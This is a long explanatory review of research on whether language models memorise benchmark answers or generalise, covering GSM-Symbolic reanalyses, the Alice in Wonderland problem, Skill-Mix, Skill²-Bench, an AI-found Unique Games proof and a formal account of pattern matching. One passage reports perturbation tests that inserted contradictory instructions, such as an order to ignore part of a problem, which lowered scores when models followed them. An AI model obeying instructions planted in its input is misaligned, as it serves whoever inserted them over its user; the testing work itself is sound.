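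In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a school problem should get it right every time, so it makes little sense to treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. Gemma2-9B sometimes failed when only the names were changed, even on problems it had solved in their original version. These failures count against the model's reliability, but they aren't good evidence that it relied on the original text, because a model that makes occasional mistakes for any reason would show the same inconsistency.

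### Giving each template its own difficulty

Długosz and colleagues re-ran 20 of the 25 models, leaving out OpenAI's four and one that they couldn't get to work. They analysed the answers with an equation much like the one for students' learning curves:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bV* + *u*ₜ,

where *p* is the probability of a right answer and *V* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The quantity of interest is *b*, the effect of being a variant. The term *u*ₜ is a random effect, which gives each template its own difficulty. If the phone problem is hard, the equation attributes that to the template, and *b* captures only the difference between original and variants. The analysis then doesn't mistake 50 failures on one hard problem for 50 independent signs that variants are hard.

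To measure the uncertainty in *b*, they drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the equation. They did this 2,000 times for each model. Because they drew whole templates, related answers stayed together, and the spread in *b* shows how much it depends on which problems were in the test.

Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The drop was statistically significant in eight models. But 20 tests at the usual 5% level would produce one false positive on average, and after a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

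The other models may still have real drops. With only 100 original questions, the test can easily miss a drop of a few points. For Phi-3-medium, the results are compatible with anything from an 87% reduction in the odds of a right answer to a 56% increase. The drops in 19 of the 20 models are also not 19 separate pieces of evidence, because all the models answered the same questions. If the variants are a little harder than the originals, nearly every model will do worse on them.

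### Larger numbers in the variants

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the numbers close to the originals and reported that the range did not increase significantly. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template about toys printed in the Mirzadeh paper can't produce the original problem. It requires a total of at least 100 and an answer of at least 85, but the original has a total of 62 and an answer of 14.

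They estimated this effect by measuring two small models' error rates on plain addition, then using those rates to predict how often each model would get all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the prediction was 82.1% with GSM-Symbolic's ranges and 86.6% with ranges that include the original values. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's full 5.9-point drop on the benchmark, but for Llama3-8B-Instruct the difference was only 0.8 points. The estimate also covers only one template, and others may have more suitable ranges.

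Długosz and colleagues checked the whole benchmark and found that numbers in the variants do tend to be larger. To see whether this mattered, they gave each question a digit load, which is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written in digits. A number that is ten times larger, and so has one more digit, adds 1 to the load. The original toy problem has a load of

log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 ≈ 5.1,

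while the GSM-Symbolic variant in the table has a load of 7.4. They then added digit load to the equation, so that *b* would show how much worse the models did on variants with the same load as the originals. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit of load cut the odds of a right answer by about 26%. At that rate, the larger numbers in the toy variant would roughly halve the odds.

After adjusting for digit load, the drop remained significant in only four of the eight models. Larger numbers may not fully explain the drop in the other four. Before the adjustment, Phi-3.5-mini's odds of a right answer on a variant were 0.33 times its odds on an original, and afterwards they were 0.59 times. For Gemma-2B, the ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49, but this was enough to make the drop non-significant because the estimate was already uncertain. Digit load is also a crude measure, as it leaves out fractions,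 number words and the size of intermediate results.

Długosz and colleagues removed arithmetic from the test more directly by asking the eight models to write short Python programs and then running them. Phi-2's scores on the original questions barely changed, at 63% and 66% with two versions of the prompt. On the variants, its score rose from 40% to 67% and 64%, so it no longer scored significantly lower on them than on the originals. If Phi-2 had been reciting solutions to the original questions, writing programs should mainly have lowered its score on those. Instead it got much better at the variants, so it had probably been choosing the right operations but making mistakes in the calculations.

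Neither digit load nor arithmetic seemed to explain the drop for Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, and the drop was significant only with the original prompt style. Długosz and colleagues attribute it to patterns learned in training. That may be right, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out extreme sensitivity to prompt format.

### Small numbers and large swings

In the "Alice in Wonderland" problem, Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) made four versions of the problem with different numbers, none above 7. They gave each version to each model at least 30 times with each style of prompt.

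GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. It averaged 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus, and under 40% for most other models. The only calculation is adding one to a small number, so it seems unlikely that one version is much harder than another.

Control questions help rule out simpler explanations. After the same opening sentence, Nezhurina and colleagues asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original, *M* + 1. The models did well on these questions, and the large swings mostly disappeared. So the models could parse the sentence, add the numbers and count Alice as a girl, but they couldn't reliably answer from her brother's point of view.

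These swings are better evidence of a fragile method than a small average drop on GSM-Symbolic is, because the difficulty does seem constant. They are weaker evidence of memorisation, because the models had no well-known original to learn when Nezhurina and colleagues first published the problem in May 2024, and a model can be fragile without having memorised anything.

Nezhurina and colleagues looked for memorisation in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released the month after they published the problem. It solved nearly all of the published versions, and also versions where Bob replaces Alice, but often failed an unpublished version that includes both Alice and Bob. They suspect that the published problem had entered the training data. To test whether this could produce such results, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. The model went from almost no right answers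 to mostly right ones on the original and Bob versions, but still did badly on the version with both. Contamination could therefore explain Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't show that it did. A month is a short time for a new problem to get into a model's training data, and the version with two named siblings may be harder to follow.

Models trained to reason at length did better, but their results were uneven. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%, and their scores varied widely with the numbers used. o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across the friends problem and two harder ones, and their scores varied much less. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that they tried few variations, so these percentages shouldn't be taken as a general measure of reasoning.

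### Changing ordinary problems without making them harder

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to many ordinary word problems. In one GSM8K question, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the new version, she sells clips to 30 friends and then a fifth as many, for a total of 36. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote a formula for each problem and proposed new values. A program checked that the formula gave the official answer with the original values, then used it to calculate the new answer.

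Barker and colleagues started with questions that GPT-OSS had answered correctly and discarded any whose new version failed their checks. That left 732 variants of questions from GSM8K and 1,597 of questions from MAWPS, a collection of shorter and more regular problems. The table compares accuracy on these variants with accuracy on the larger sample of originals they came from.

| Model | GSM8K originals | GSM8K variants | MAWPS originals | MAWPS variants |
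| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma4 31B | 81% | 74% | 94% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83% | 81% | 88% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 88% | 96% | 99% |

Barker and colleagues report much larger drops on GSM8K, of 26 points for Gemma4, 19 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12 for GPT-OSS. They subtract each model's score on the variants from 100%, because GPT-OSS had solved every original problem. But the other two models hadn't solved every original, so their drops include some mistakes they would have made on the originals too. Even GPT-OSS might not solve all the originals a second time.

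The drops of 2 to 7 points in the table probably understate the true drops. The questions that survived the selection are likely to be easier than average, which would explain why all three models scored higher on the MAWPS variants than on the originals. The true drops on GSM8K probably lie between the two sets of figures. Barker and colleagues could settle this by retesting all three models on the original versions of the same 732 questions. Some of the remaining mistakes may also come from answers that were cut off, or from faulty variants, since automatic checks can miss a sentence that no longer makes sense.

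Another way to avoid making the arithmetic harder is to keep the numbers the same. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) starts from the same 100 GSM8K questions that Mirzadeh and colleagues used. Golsefid had a language model alter them in seven ways, at five levels from light to heavy, and kept the 4,473 versions that passed automatic checks. The table shows average results for three of the seven kinds of change, with heavier changes given more weight.

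| Model | Original | Paraphrased | With typing errors | Reformatted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 81.2% |
| Phi4-mini | 72.3% | 68.5% | 47.2% | 73.2% |

Paraphrasing lowered every model's score by less than 4 points, so none of them depended heavily on the exact wording. The two stronger models also handled typing errors and new layouts well. Adding contradictory instructions to the problem, such as an order to ignore part of it, lowered scores more, to 87% for o4-mini and 74% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But as with the false rule that misled GPT-5-mini, the models may have lost points because they followed the added instructions, rather than because they understood the problem poorly.

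Paraphrasing a problem doesn't make the arithmetic harder, as GSM-Symbolic's new numbers can, but it keeps the original answer, so a model that recognises the problem can still recall the answer. A combined test would paraphrase the problem and replace its numbers with others of similar difficulty.

### When a drop counts as evidence

A lower score on variants is evidence of reliance on the original text only if the variants are no harder than the originals. Test designers can help keep them from being harder by choosing number ranges in which the original numbers would be typical, as in the invented toy problem. They can also give the model a calculator or test it separately on the sums alone. If it gets 71 + 47 + 30 wrong without the story, the same mistake in the toy problem is not evidence of memorisation.

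By this standard, the evidence that models recite GSM8K is fairly weak. Phi-2, a small and old model, had the clearest drop on GSM-Symbolic, and most of it seems to come from arithmetic. Among the leading models of 2024, GPT-4o and o1-mini had no measurable drop, and o1-preview's drop of 3.3 points was less than twice the standard deviation of its scores across the test sets. The 2026 studies tested small, open or older models, not the strongest models of late 2026. A large drop in those would be surprising, given that GPT-4o had no measurable drop.

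If a model's score doesn't drop on the variants, memorised answers can't explain the score, as long as the new numbers change the answers and the variants weren't in the training data. The second condition is getting harder to meet. Mirzadeh and colleagues released their templates and the 5,000 questions, so newer models' training data may include them. Anyone testing a newer model should generate new variants.

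Even on new variants, a model could succeed by using a shortcut that is broader than memorisation but narrower than understanding. For example, it could solve every version of the toy problem by subtracting all the smaller numbers from the largest. To expose that shortcut, a test has to change the problem itself, perhaps by having the nephew lose some blocks before the new total is counted. The nonsense-word versions of logic problems have a similar weakness, because a model could still rely on their familiar sentence patterns.

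Golsefid's unanswerable questions are a test of this kind. When a problem left out essential information, the models flagged this in more than 90% of cases. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged it in only 7% to 8% of cases, and otherwise did the arithmetic. The prompt had asked for a final number, which may have contributed to this, but the models still flagged missing information under the same prompt. It seems more likely that they were following a routine that works on almost any school problem, including ones they have never seen, and doesn't include checking whether the story makes sense.

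## Tasks whose answers are unlikely to be in the training data

Even a reworded problem may be in a model's training data, and outsiders often can't check. Testers can instead draw each task at random from so many possibilities that the training data probably contain only a small share of them. If a model succeeds on a larger share than that, some of its answers must not have come from that data, and we can conclude this without seeing it.

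### Skill-Mix

*SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, October 2023) describes a test based on this idea, which uses 101 language skills and 100 topics. The skills include metaphor, red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question) and self-serving bias (taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances). Each skill has an entry or listing in Wikipedia, so it almost certainly appears in a large model's training data. The topics, such as sewing, duelling and beekeeping, are fairly rare in ordinary text.

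For each question, a program picks *k* skills and one topic at random, and the model must write at most *k* − 1 sentences on the topic that show all *k* skills. One question asked GPT-4 to write about duelling using metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and statistical syllogism (reasoning from most cases to a particular one). Its duellist calls the fight a "dance with steel" and says his victory is as certain as an object's fall to the ground. He claims to be nimble, like most duellists of his reputation, and says only uneven ground could defeat him. Yu and colleagues needed more than seven minutes for each of the four-skill questions they tried themselves.

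The number of ways to choose five skills from 101 is

(101 × 100 × 99 × 98 × 97) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 79,208,745,

or about 79 million. With 100 topics, that makes 7.9 billion possible questions. But training data are enormous too. GPT-4's are secret, so Yu and colleagues used RedPajama, a public collection of training text with up to 50 billion sentences, as a stand-in. They then had to estimate how many of the combinations those sentences already contain.

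### The counting argument

The estimate uses four quantities:

- *p*ₛ is the average share of short passages in the corpus that show a given skill.
- *p*ₜ is the average share that are about a given topic.
- *L* is the number of sentences in the corpus, which stands in for the number of passages, since a passage can start at any sentence.
- *α*ₖ is the share of combinations of *k* skills and a topic for which the model earns full marks.

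If skills and topics occur independently, the chance that a passage shows *k* particular skills and covers a particular topic is *p*ₛᵏ*p*ₜ. The corpus should therefore contain about *p*ₛᵏ*p*ₜ*L* passages for each combination, or about *C* × *p*ₛᵏ*p*ₜ*L* passages across all *C* combinations. The model succeeds on *α*ₖ*C* combinations.

In the worst case, every one of those passages covers a different combination, and the model succeeds on all the combinations they cover. Even then, more than a third of its successes must be new if the passages number less than two-thirds of the successes:

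*C* × *p*ₛᵏ*p*ₜ*L* < ⅔ × *α*ₖ*C*, which simplifies to *α*ₖ > 1.5 × *p*ₛᵏ*p*ₜ*L*.

*C* cancels out, so the conclusion depends on how rare each combination is compared with the model's success rate, and having billions of possible questions is not enough by itself.

To estimate the frequencies, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 look for skills and topics in thousands of random three-sentence passages. They dropped 17 skills that appeared in at least 5% of passages. For the rest, they put *p*ₛ at no more than 0.0144 and *p*ₜ at no more than 0.0022, each with 95% confidence. With *L* = 5 × 10¹⁰, the results are:

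| Skills combined | Expected passages per combination | Success rate needed | GPT-4's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.068 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.00098 | 0.0015 | 0.08 |

GPT-4 passed both times, and no other tested model did. Its rates come from the strictest scoring, which gave no credit for a skill that the answer mentioned by name. A combination counted as a success if any of three attempts earned full marks. This rule suits an argument about what the model can produce, but a single attempt would succeed less often. These scores are for a 2023 model, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

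### Problems with the estimate

Yu and colleagues overstate this result by calling it a guarantee. For five skills, the margin between 0.12 and 0.10 is tiny. They tested 100 combinations, and the strict score seems to use only those without any of the 17 common skills. About 39 of 100 random sets of five would contain none of those skills, so GPT-4's 0.12 probably represents about five successes, with a standard error of about 0.05.

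GPT-4 may also have trained on far more text than RedPajama contains. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) repeated the estimate for a corpus of 2 trillion words and word fragments instead of 1.2 trillion. The expected number of passages per combination rose to 0.11. That would raise the rate needed to about 0.17, which is higher than GPT-4 achieved.

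The result for six skills has much more room for error, because GPT-4's rate is about 54 times the rate needed. But that margin could nearly disappear if the skills aren't independent. Writers who use one rhetorical device may well use others, and Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills. Suppose each pair of skills occurs together 30% more often than chance, and these effects multiply. Six skills form 15 pairs, so the full set would occur 1.3¹⁵, or about 51, times as often as the formula predicts. Clustering can also widen the margin, because if textbooks keep repeating the same few sets of skills, the corpus covers fewer different combinations than the formula allows for.

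Passage length creates another difficulty. Yu and colleagues measured *p*ₛ on passages of three sentences, but an answer with six skills can have five sentences, and longer passages have room for more skills. If each skill's frequency rises in proportion to length, the rate needed for six skills increases by a factor of (5/3)⁶, to about 0.03. For five skills and four sentences, the rate needed becomes about 0.43. GPT-4 would then still pass with six skills, based on perhaps two or three successes, but fail clearly with five.

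The success rates also depend on GPT-4's grading of its own answers. Yu and colleagues found that model graders tended to give higher scores to models from their own family, although the effect was smaller for GPT models. Under the ordinary scoring, GPT-4 gave itself a success rate of 0.36 for five skills and 0.29 for six. The other grader, LLaMA-2-70B, gave it 0.63 and 0.27, so GPT-4's scores for itself weren't unusually high. Both graders may still have been too lenient. They usually gave more than 90% of answers the point for making sense, while five human researchers who graded a few answers were stricter on that point. Full marks require every point, so stricter grading could easily remove two or three successes.

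GPT-4 probably still wrote some combinations it had never seen, but we don't know how. In the duelling passage, nearly every skill has its own phrase, and each phrase could closely resemble one in the training data. A model could write such a passage by recalling a stock phrase for each skill and joining them. This is close to what critics mean by "stochastic parrot", so new combinations alone don't refute that criticism. A harder test could make the skills depend on each other, so that joining separate phrases wouldn't be enough. For example, it could ask for a red herring that is itself a valid argument of a specified form.

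### Why models might learn to combine skills

Skill-Mix grew partly out of a theory that predicts this kind of ability. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) represents language as a network with skills on one side and short passages on the other. A line joins a skill to a passage if understanding the passage requires that skill. Arora and Goyal assume that an unknown process picks skills at random and turns them into passages, and that multiple-choice questions like those in the Winograd Schema Challenge can test whether a model understands the passages.

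They don't try to explain how training works. Instead, they start from scaling laws, which are measured formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as it gets more parameters and data. For one family of models, the error is

*A* + *B*/*N*^0.34 + *C*/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of data, and *A*, *B* and *C* are constants. *A* reflects the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the excess error, and they roughly halve when *N* and *D* both grow tenfold. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on the comprehension questions fall in step with the excess error.

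From these assumptions, they prove that a model's ability to use several skills together improves almost as fast as its ability to use them one at a time. A tenfold increase in scale roughly doubles the number of skills it can combine. Their proof uses random graphs, but a simpler calculation illustrates the result. If a model fails at each skill 10% of the time, it gets three right together with probability 0.9³, or 73%. If the failure rate halves to 5%, it gets six right together with almost the same probability, 0.95⁶, or 74%.

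With 10,000 skills, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ sets of four, or some 8,000 for every sentence in RedPajama. A model that can handle even a tenth of those sets must handle many that it never saw. The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but it relies heavily on them. It assumes that text mixes skills at random, which real text doesn't do, and the scaling laws it uses already include improvement on unseen text. The theory also doesn't define what it means to combine skills, so it can't distinguish a general rule from a large collection of phrases that fit together.

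Zhao and colleagues tested whether small models could learn to combine skills from examples. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B on 13,957 short texts written by GPT-4, each showing one, two or three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones, while skills from other groups, such as logic and everyday physics, always appeared alone.

Training raised the success rate on combinations of three of those other skills from 4% to 37%. With four skills, more than any training text had shown, the rate rose from 1% to 9%. Training only on the single-skill texts raised the success rate on individual skills from 46% to 87% but left the rate for three skills at 5%, so better knowledge of each skill can't explain the main gain. GPT-4 had both written the training texts and graded the answers, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude 3 Opus on combinations drawn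 from all the skills. With this grader, the success rate for three skills rose from 7% to 57%.

They conclude that the model learned a "meta-skill" for combining skills. That is plausible, but such a skill could be quite narrow. The examples also showed how to fit several devices into very few sentences, and an answer that breaks the length limit can't earn full marks. Counting the skills shown in each answer, whatever its length, would help separate improvement in combining skills from improvement in writing compactly.

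### Skill²-Bench

Many tasks call for different skills one after another, not all at once. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) tests models on such tasks with Skill²-Bench, which covers 558 skills in nine areas, including mathematics, coding, planning and creative writing. Each of its 300 test tasks has two to ten steps, with consecutive steps from different areas. For example, a model might have to work out a quantity and then use it to plan a schedule. The paper compares accuracy on these tasks with accuracy on questions that need only one skill. The table gives averages over five areas.

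| Model | One skill | Mixed skills | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 76.3% | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0% | 70.7% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 68.2% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.9% | 19.9% | 10.0 |

All eight leading commercial models tested scored about 4 to 10 points lower on the mixed tasks. The strongest models therefore kept most of their accuracy when a skill appeared in an unfamiliar sequence.

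He and colleagues also measured how hard it is to switch from one skill to another. Their measure, skill entropy, divides a model's average accuracy on the two skills alone by its accuracy when one follows the other, after adding 0.1 to both figures. If a model scores 80% and 60% on two skills alone but 50% on the pair, the skill entropy is (0.7 + 0.1)/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 1.3. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to set the skill entropy values for all the models. GPT-5.5's score fell from 74.6% on the tasks with the easiest switches to 71.9% on those with the hardest, while GPT-5.4-mini's hardly changed.

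A common mistake was to reuse the skill from the previous step. After a geometry calculation, one small model answered a creative-writing step with a short number instead of a passage. Code Llama may have made a similar mistake when eight subtractions in the prompt made it worse at addition.

The tasks in Skill²-Bench are less certain to be new than their unusual combinations of skills suggest. Many of the steps come from public test questions, such as those in MMLU-Pro, a collection of academic exam questions. A language model rewrote these questions to fit a story but kept the original answers, so a tested model could recall the answer to a step even if the sequence is new. Some of the drop may also come from unclear rewriting, or from mistakes in one step causing mistakes in the next, rather than from switching skills.

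### Open mathematical problems solved in 2026

Testers who use an unsolved problem don't need to estimate how often its solution appears in the training data, but grading can be harder. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of ten research-level problems, notes that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. A proof assistant such as Lean removes much of this difficulty. This program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so it rejects a proof that merely resembles a valid one.

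In October 2026, OpenAI published *The Unique Games Theorem*, in which one of its models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot in 2002, with a certificate in Lean. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each item needs one of several colours, and each rule links two items so that the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find one by trying each colour for one item and following the rules from there. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where the best colouring breaks a few rules from puzzles where every colouring breaks nearly all of them, so no fast method can do this unless P = NP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that this implies many optimisation problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard method does.

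The model can't have retrieved this proof from its training data, because nobody had one. An obscure problem might have a forgotten solution somewhere in the literature, but that is hardly possible for one of the best-known questions in theoretical computer science. The model probably did have a lot of relevant work to draw on, since human researchers were making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result amid rumours of the AI proof.

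Still, the proof doesn't seem to just rearrange familiar parts. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper extremely hard to read, but said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code in this kind of proof represents each possible colour as a long string of values, so that checking a few values can expose an inconsistent colouring. Moshkovitz said the new code was different from both the "long code" and the "short code", which were already known in the field. This makes the proof much stronger evidence of novelty than a paragraph that combines six rhetorical devices.

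Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's October results took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each. That is far too little to find a long proof by trying steps at random, so the model must have been good at choosing promising ones.

We can't judge how reliable that ability is from one proof. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and released 372 results, or 9% of the total. It described 63% of those as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. A low success rate on problems nobody had solved isn't a sign of weak mathematics, but it doesn't measure any particular skill either. We can't infer from the Unique Games proof how often the same model would make mistakes in long division, or whether it would detect an impossible premise in a school problem. The *OpenAI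 Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results, describes the model as internal and unreleased, so outsiders can't easily find out.

The finished proof also doesn't show how the model found it, because the reasons a theorem is true needn't match the steps that led to the proof. The model may have planned the new code from the start, or it may have tried many variations on known codes until one worked. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the results, along with compressed summaries of the model's attempts. Fuller records would at least show which ideas the model tried and abandoned.

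## A formal definition of pattern matching and its predictions

Researchers who train a small model themselves know every example it has seen. If they also had an exact definition of pattern matching, they could work out in advance which new questions a pattern matcher could answer. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) propose and test such a definition in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Under their definition, pattern matching depends on whether the training data show that parts of two questions are interchangeable, not on whether the questions look alike.

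### Swaps and coverage

Suppose a task turns three symbols into one, and a learner has seen that *f*(1, 2, 5) = 8 and *f*(3, 4, 5) = 8. The numbers are only labels. Because the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) gave the same result when followed by 5, the learner may treat them as interchangeable. If it does, and it has also seen that *f*(1, 2, 6) = 9, it will predict that *f*(3, 4, 6) = 9.

This prediction will be right if the task has two hidden steps,

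*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃),

and the first step turns both pairs into the same intermediate value. The second step then can't tell the pairs apart, whatever the third symbol is. The learner never sees the intermediate value and has to infer from the results that the pairs share one.

Chang and colleagues call two fragments of an input functionally *k*-equivalent if they meet two conditions. The training data must contain both fragments in at least *k* shared contexts, where a context is the rest of the input, and the fragments must give the same result in every context they share. (Composition equivalence, a term that Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, use for different sequences of operations that amount to the same function, is a separate idea.)

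The next step is to draw a substitution graph. It has a point for every possible input, and a line joins two inputs if swapping equivalent fragments turns one into the other. The coverage of a training set is every input that can be reached along these lines from a training example. Suppose the learner has also seen that *f*(3, 4, 7) = 2 and *f*(7, 8, 7) = 2, which makes five examples in all. With *k* = 1, some new inputs are in coverage and others are not:

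| New input | Prediction | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 4, 6) | 9 | Swapping (3, 4) for (1, 2) gives a training example |
| (7, 8, 6) | 9 | Swapping (7, 8) for (3, 4), then (3, 4) for (1, 2), gives the same example |
| (3, 4, 9) | None | The swaps lead only to (1, 2, 9) and (7, 8, 9), which are also new |
| (2, 1, 5) | None | The pair (2, 1) never appears in training |

The second row shows that swaps can be chained, since (7, 8) and (1, 2) never appear in the same context. With *k* = 2, none of the four inputs is in coverage, because no two pairs share more than one context. If the learner also saw that *f*(1, 2, 7) = 2, then (1, 2) and (3, 4) would share two contexts, and (3, 4, 6) would be in coverage again.

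### Testing the definition with random tables

Chang and colleagues made tasks like this from 50 symbols, with a table of 50 × 50 = 2,500 random entries for each step. Random tables contain no general rules for a model to learn, such as the rule in ordinary arithmetic that the order of the numbers in a sum doesn't matter. They set aside 30% of each table and built training examples only from the remaining entries. This left about 61,000 possible inputs, from which they sampled 10,000.

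They trained a GPT-2-type model with 96 million parameters from scratch on these examples, showing it the three symbols and the final result. They then tested it on 2,000 questions that needed new combinations of table entries used in training, and on another 2,000 that needed at least one entry never used in training.

For each question in the first set, they calculated the largest *k* at which it was still in coverage. Accuracy rose with this number. The model learned questions with many supporting contexts early, while those with few improved late, even over 50,000 passes through the data. On the second set, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, the rate for guessing, no matter how long the model trained.

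A rough calculation shows why a single shared context is weak evidence. With 10,000 examples, a typical pair of symbols shares at least one context with about 21 pairs that have the same intermediate value. But about 1,700 pairs have a different intermediate value, and about 12 of those will look interchangeable with the original pair because they happened to give the same result in the only context they share. Requiring two shared contexts (*k* = 2) leaves about 8 correct matches and fewer than 0.1 false ones. So a learner that accepted one shared context would make many wrong swaps, and being in coverage at *k* = 1 doesn't guarantee a right prediction. This fits another result in the paper. With 5,000 examples, every question in the first set was in coverage at *k* = 1, but the model needed about 20,000 to answer nearly all of them correctly.

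Accuracy might rise with *k* only because the model is better on familiar pairs, since pairs that appear often in training also tend to share more contexts with other pairs. Comparing questions whose pairs appear equally often but share different numbers of contexts would separate the effect of familiarity from that of shared contexts.

Chang and colleagues compared the model's internal states (the lists of numbers it computes at each layer) for different inputs. States for pairs with the same intermediate value were more alike than states for other pairs. This clustering was stronger for questions with more supporting contexts and absent for questions outside coverage. When they replaced a state with one from an input with a different intermediate value, the model's answer tended to change to match. The model had therefore formed something that worked like the hidden intermediate value without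 having been shown one.

The logit lens, a common tool that translates a model's internal states into its vocabulary, could not read these clusters. It worked only when the model was also trained on the first step by itself and both steps used the same table. A model may therefore be using an intermediate value even when the logit lens doesn't find one.

### How much data a two-step task needs

Chang and colleagues also proved how many examples a pattern matcher needs before it can answer every new combination of known table entries. Let *n* be the number of symbols and *N* the number of random training examples. For large *n*, and ignoring logarithmic factors, a learner that answers correctly throughout its *k*-coverage will very probably succeed if *N* is at least about

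*n*^(2.5 − 0.5/*k*).

The exponent is 2 for *k* = 1 and 2.25 for *k* = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as *k* grows. The bound is provably tight for *k* of 2 or more, meaning that on some two-step tasks a learner with fewer examples will very probably fail.

We can get the exponent from a short counting argument. There are *n*³ possible inputs, so each is in the training set with probability *p* of about *N*/*n*³. Two pairs both appear with a given third symbol with probability *p*², and with *k* given third symbols with probability *p*^(2*k*). There are roughly *n*^*k* ways to choose the *k* symbols, and each pair has about *n* potential partners with the same intermediate value. The expected number of partners that the data reveal is therefore about

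*n* × *n*^*k* × *p*^(2*k*).

If this is well below 1, most pairs have no partner to swap with. Setting it to 1 gives *p* = *n*^(−0.5 − 0.5/*k*), and multiplying by *n*³ gives the formula for *N*. The full proof uses results about random graphs to show that, at about the point where every pair has a partner, chains of swaps also link all the pairs that share an intermediate value.

With *k* = 2, doubling the number of symbols multiplies the number of examples needed by about 4.8. The number of possible inputs grows by a factor of 8, so the learner needs a smaller share of them.

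To test this on real models, Chang and colleagues varied the number of symbols from 50 to 200 and looked for the smallest training set that gave 99% accuracy on new combinations. The measured exponent was 2.26. It was 2.13 for a model with 68 million parameters and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion, so making the model about 20 times larger did not reduce the need for data. Mamba, which has a different architecture, also gave an exponent in the predicted range.

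An exponent of 3 would have counted against the theory, because it would mean that the models needed a fixed share of all inputs. But any value from 2 to 2.5 fits some choice of *k*, and Chang and colleagues didn't fix *k* in advance. The measurements are also too coarse to determine *k*. The researchers located each threshold only to within about 25%, and over a fourfold range in the number of symbols, an error of that size at one end could change the exponent by about 0.2.

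### Path ambiguity

Pattern matching works less well if one symbol affects the answer in two ways. In a shopping problem, for example, the number of items might determine both the discount and the postage. Chang and colleagues built a task like this by letting the second step use *x*₂ directly:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₂, *x*₃).

Now (1, 2) and (3, 4) may give different results even if they have the same intermediate value, because the second step also takes the 2 or the 4 as input. The learner can safely swap pairs only if they also share the second symbol, as (1, 2) and (3, 2) do. Chang and colleagues call this problem path ambiguity. In the ordinary two-step task with 50 symbols, each pair has about 35 interchangeable partners in the part of the table used for training, but here it has fewer than one on average.

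The GPT-2-type model failed to master the new task in the usual training time, even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible examples. The version with 1.5 billion parameters did no better. After 36,000 passes through the data, the original model reached 96%, but its internal states clustered by the combination of intermediate value and second symbol, not by intermediate value alone.

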